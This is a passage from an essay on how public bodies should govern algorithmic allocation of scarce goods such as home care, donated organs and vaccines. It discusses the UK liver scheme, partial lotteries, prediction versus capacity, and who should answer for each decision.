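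Green's treatment of discretion fits scarce goods badly. He thinks machine learning may suit pure prediction but not decisions that balance a prediction against other factors, because these call for discretion. Home care always involves such a balance, for instance between helping the worst off and doing the most good. But a caseworker who sets that balance separately in each case will treat similar applicants differently. The councillors can set the balance once, in public, by choosing the weight w, and leave the caseworker to deal with facts the formula misses.

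Approval also takes time, and the delay harms applicants if the new rule is better. In the earlier example, giving places to people like B instead of people like A kept about 15 more people per hundred out of nursing homes. With 200 places, a year of hearings would mean about 30 avoidable admissions. But nobody can know that figure without testing the rule. During the hearings, the agency can run the new ranking alongside the old one without acting on it, which would give the council some of the evidence it needs. The council could also approve the rule for one year and vote again after seeing the results.

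Small agencies may not be able to afford the experiments. Cities that buy the same product could share the cost of an evaluation, though each would still have to check the product on its own applicants. An agency with very little money could keep a simple points table, which is cheaper to test.

Capture is harder to prevent. The supplier, professional bodies and well-organised families will probably attend a hearing, but housebound applicants won't. A majority may also support a rule that neglects a small group. Green accepts that getting the public to take part effectively remains an open challenge. The council can publish who would gain and lose under each option and send staff to interview housebound applicants. Organised groups would still have influence, but without a hearing, the supplier and the agency would choose the rule alone. Even after a poorly attended hearing, the agency could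 tell applicants that the public had approved what was really the agency's own choice.

### Kidneys, livers and vaccines

In the United States, a national network of transplant professionals, patients and donor families sets the rule for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. In the 2000s, its kidney committee considered ranking patients largely by how many extra years of life a transplant would give them. This would have produced more years of life from the same kidneys, but it would have moved older patients down the list, and critics doubted that the extra years could be predicted accurately enough.

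After about ten years of drafts, hearings and public comments, the network adopted a compromise that took effect in December 2014. The 20% of kidneys expected to last longest go first to the 20% of adult patients expected to live longest after a transplant. For the other kidneys, waiting time counts heavily. The network also began counting waiting time from a patient's first dialysis, which helped people whose doctors had referred them late.

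The US organ transplant network has since revised its kidney allocation rule. Hospitals had used a formula that adjusted its estimate of kidney function for Black patients. The adjustment made some of them look healthier than they were and delayed the start of their waiting time. The network banned the formula in 2022 and then required hospitals to restore the lost time. The original rule took ten years to develop, which is too long for most agencies, but the process left a public record of the options and the objections to them.

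When Britain introduced a national scheme for allocating livers in 2018, it chose to rank patients by how much they would gain from a transplant. The scheme covers most adults on the waiting list and livers from donors who died after a brain injury, which make up about half of all donated livers. According to the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, the health service also considered treating the sickest first and giving each liver to the person likely to live longest with it. For each liver, an algorithm estimates every patient's chance of being alive in five years with and without the transplant. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer.

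NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, says in *National Liver Offering Scheme* that it expected the scheme to gain more years of life from the available livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Deaths on the list fell in the first two years, but the gap in waiting times between younger and older patients grew. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap later reached 156 days, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*.

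If the headline's "four times" refers to the same two groups, younger patients were waiting about 208 days and older patients about 52. Younger patients would then be worse off than before, with an average wait 36 days longer, but most of the wider gap would come from faster transplants for older patients, whose average wait would have fallen by about 80 days.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, make the more serious criticism that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they are. The five-year window may help explain this. Suppose a transplant would raise a 30-year-old's chance of surviving five years from 70% to 90%, and a 65-year-old's from 40% to 80%. The older patient gains 40 percentage points and the younger one 20, so the older patient gets the liver. The younger patient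 might have lived another 40 years with it, but the calculation ignores everything after the fifth year. The five-year limit therefore affects who gets a liver, though it may have looked like a technical matter because longer predictions are harder.

In a 2023 letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues questioned some of the score's results and called for transparency. NHS Blood and Transplant says that difficult decisions are unavoidable and that the system saves lives, but it set up a review that asked patients and their families for their views on the scheme's goals and how well it works.

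Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation, without specifying what would change. Rowe co-wrote the letter to The Lancet, so a critic of the score is now helping to revise the scheme. But the medical director and senior managers make the final decisions, whereas Green would require approval from the public or a democratically accountable body.

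Stanford's hospital in California had a much simpler problem in December 2020, when it used a points formula to decide which staff would get its first Covid-19 vaccines. Almost none of its residents, the doctors in specialist training, were in the first group, although many of them treated Covid patients. Residents were mostly young, and because they moved between departments, they missed points that other staff got for where they worked. When they protested, hospital representatives blamed a complex algorithm, but the computer had followed a short set of rules written by people at the hospital. The hospital could have found this fault without a public hearing by counting the selected staff by job title before sending the invitations, which would have taken a few minutes.

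### What each tool can fix

An agency first needs a named owner of the rule, someone who knows what it predicts and has the power to suspend it. The Australian applicant who wanted to know why she was at level 3 could have taken her question to this person. But the owner can't help if the contractor refuses to disclose the rule's weights.

An impact assessment requires the owner to write down who could lose and how badly, before the agency has spent much on the project. But the people who want the project often write the assessment, and vague terms such as "moderate impact" commit them to very little. The city agency could make the assessment more informative by applying the new rule to last year's 1,000 applicants and counting how many would have lost a place.

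Tests before launch should also measure how well predictions match outcomes and what the caseworker adds. These tests can miss differences that nobody looks for. If the agency compares results by age and sex but not by language, it may overlook a flaw that affects people who speak little English. Applicants may also answer questions differently once they know how much each answer counts.

Publishing the weights lets outsiders check a result and argue about the rule itself, but it is less useful when the model is too complex to follow. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares a complex model of German unemployment with a decision tree small enough to fit on one page. The share of high-risk jobseekers found was only 1% to 8% lower with the tree, depending on how many people the employment service could screen. A public body could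 reasonably accept that loss for a rule its caseworkers can explain. Publication may help families tailor their answers, but secrecy may give an advantage to families who can pay for expert advice.

To reconstruct a refusal, an investigator needs the data the agency had that day, the model version, the score, the threshold, and any change the reviewer made, with the reason for it. These records can show whether a mistake arose in the form, the model or the review, but not whether the rule was right. The agency must also protect the intimate details they contain. If it keeps its logs for only six months, the minimum under the EU's AI Act, an applicant who falls in the eighth month after a refusal may never find out what went wrong.

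Outcome audits are used to find patterns that can't be seen in any single file. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, for example, examines the scheme's effects on the waiting list, offers and transplants. Audits take time, and the result depends on what the auditors measure. If the liver scheme's auditors had counted only deaths on the waiting list, they could have reported success without noticing how long younger patients waited. Auditors of the city agency would also have to follow the 800 people it refused, because they would miss most of the harm if they looked only at those with carers.

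A refusal letter should tell the applicant what the agency recorded about her, which facts counted most and how to challenge the result. The recorded facts may be the most useful part, because she knows whether they are true. Reasons are less useful if the facts are right and she objects to the rule. An agency can also send everyone the same vague paragraph and claim to have explained its decision.

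Whoever hears an appeal needs the power to change the result. The city agency could hold back ten of its 200 places for successful appeals, so that no other applicant loses her place, and then offer any that remain to the next people on the list.

Most appeals do not question the allocation rule. Ji (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that ways of challenging an algorithm's decision usually take its target as given. An appeals panel therefore also needs the power to report flaws in the rule to its owner, who should have to reply publicly. NHS Blood and Transplant's liver selection policy calls for regular review and has a separate route for exceptional cases.

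### A lottery near the threshold

These tools leave open whether an agency should rank people as finely as its model allows. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson propose a partial lottery. People with the strongest claims get places outright, and those nearest the threshold enter a draw for the rest, with better odds for stronger claims.

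Limiting the draw in this way answers an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker. If everyone enters, a person who would lose only a finger without a medicine might win it ahead of someone who would die without it. A partial lottery can keep people with such unequal claims out of the same draw.

Jain and colleagues tested the idea on Swiss unemployment records, assuming there was enough help for a quarter of the people. When they selected the people with the highest scores, about 63% went on to spend at least a year out of work. Allocating half the places by lottery reduced this share by only 0.8%.

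They also tried a lottery based on disagreement between models. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data and gave a place to anyone whom all 11 selected. People whom only some versions selected entered a draw, with odds that depended on how many versions had selected them. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places, with a loss of 0.2%.

The city agency could give 100 places to the top 100 applicants and hold a draw for the other 100 among those ranked 101st to 300th. If their scores are close, each has roughly an even chance. Someone who fell from 190th to 230th because of a mistake on the form would lose her place under strict ranking, but her chances in the draw would barely change. Errors still matter at the edges of the draw, where dropping from 95th to 105th turns a certain place into a roughly even chance, and dropping from 295th to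 305th removes the chance.

Under strict ranking, someone who comes 230th every year, below the cutoff, never gets a place. If a lottery gives her an even chance each year, the probability that she misses out three years running is one in eight. Lotteries can be especially useful when several organisations rely on similar scores, because otherwise they may all refuse the same people.

The council would have to decide how many places to put in the draw. Jain and colleagues found that the losses grow disproportionately as the lottery gets larger. The agency would also need to hold the draw in public or have an outsider verify it, because otherwise an official could privately repeat it until she liked the result. A lottery also doesn't correct a wrong target.

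### More places or a better model

An agency with extra money could improve its model or help more people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares these options with a "prediction-access ratio", the gain from slightly expanding access divided by the gain from slightly improving prediction.

In his simplest case, the benefits of help follow a bell curve, and the ratio is the square root of the share of variation that the model explains, divided by the share of people who get help. If the city's model explained 16% of the variation in benefit and 20% of applicants got a carer, the ratio would be 0.4 / 0.2, or 2. On the model's scale, expanding access slightly would do about twice as much good as an equally small improvement in prediction. If only 2% got a carer, the ratio would be 20. Intuitively, when most applicants would benefit, helping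 two people does more good than working hard to identify the one who would benefit most.

Perdomo limits the result to interventions that help most people who get them, and to planners who know what each option costs. He also assumes that the agency can directly predict the effect of help, which is difficult in practice.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use a similar ratio for a different goal, finding as many of the worst-off people as possible. They conclude that better prediction matters most when a model explains almost nothing or is already nearly perfect. In between, expanding capacity usually brings a larger gain. Their complex model of German unemployment explained only 15% of the variation in how long people stayed out of work. About 15% of the cases lasted more than a year. To find three quarters of these long cases, the employment service would have had to screen roughly 40% of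 jobseekers.

Their formula also assumes bell curves. Suppose the city agency most wants to reach the 200 worst-off of its 1,000 applicants, and its model explains 25% of the variation in need. The formula gives these results:

| Option | Places | Variation explained | Worst-off applicants reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current arrangement | 200 | 25% | 87 |
| Better model | 200 | 35% | 98 |
| More places | 300 | 25% | 115 |

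The better model reaches 11 more of these applicants, and the extra places reach 28 more. By this measure, the extra places are better value if they cost less than about two and a half times as much as the model. They may well cost more than that, because the agency must pay carers every year. In the German example, capacity refers to screening, which is probably much cheaper than a year of home care. But a model that explains ten percentage points more of the variation may not exist, since the German researchers had detailed administrative records and still explained only 15%.

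*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It simulates one rule that treats patients above a fixed risk threshold until capacity runs out, and another that selects those who would benefit most per unit of resource. The second rule had a greater advantage when capacity was tighter. But predictive accuracy was the same under both rules, so the simulation supports choosing a better rule rather than buying a more accurate model.

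A council could also direct help to whole neighbourhoods instead of ranking individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends work by Shirali and colleagues, who found in a simple model that targeting individuals does better only when inequality between neighbourhoods is low and the budget is high. Targeting neighbourhoods requires less personal data, but it may miss someone who lives alone in a prosperous street.

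Technology may greatly increase the number of livers available for transplant, which a better ranking of patients would not do by itself. Machines can supply donated livers with oxygenated fluid, giving doctors time to test organs they might otherwise have rejected. If 15 pilot centres succeed, surgeons could carry out 200 more liver transplants a year, according to the British Liver Trust's *New Pilot Assessment and Recovery Centres could save hundreds of lives* (2026). For comparison, the Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026) reports that 584 adults were on the active waiting list at the end of March 2025.

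### Dividing the duties at the home-care agency

The city agency can assign each decision to someone who has the information and authority to make it.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, target variable, weight w and size of the lottery | City council, by public vote | The number of places and the order of priority |
| Whether to use, change or suspend the model | Head of the agency, as owner of the rule | Whether the system carries out the council's rule, and whether staff have enough time |
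| How to build and run the model | Contractor's analysts | Accuracy, records and disclosure of known weaknesses |
| Whether the facts are right and the case is exceptional | Caseworker | Care in checking the file, and reasons for any exception |
| Whether to change a result on appeal | Independent panel | A fair hearing, and reports of faults in the rule |
| What to measure in the yearly audit | Outside auditor | An accurate public account of who gained and who lost |

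The council's vote should apply to one version of the model. The analysts can fix a coding error without a new vote if they record the change and report it, but they need a new vote to replace the target variable or change the order of priority. The councillors should not approve the model if the contractor won't disclose enough for them to understand it.

Exceptions need a limit as well. The caseworker could have five places in reserve for applicants whose circumstances the form can't record, such as a daughter who provides all the care and is close to exhaustion. She should give a written reason for each exception and ask a colleague to check it. She should not use these places to help people she thinks the council ranked too low, because that would replace the council's priorities with her own. If the same kind of exception keeps arising, the head of the agency should propose changing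 the rule. These five places and the ten for appeals would come out of the 200, so the council should approve both reserves in advance.

Suppose the applicant who lost a foot is refused and then falls at home. The appeals panel finds "no foot problems" in her record and gives her a reserved place. If the caseworker had time to compare the form with the medical file, she must explain why she missed the error. If she had only three minutes, the head of the agency must explain that limit. The head must also explain why the form had no way to record an amputation, and have the form corrected before the next assessments. If every entry had been correct and the applicant had still ranked too low, her complaint would concern the order of priority or the number of places, and the councillors would have to answer it.
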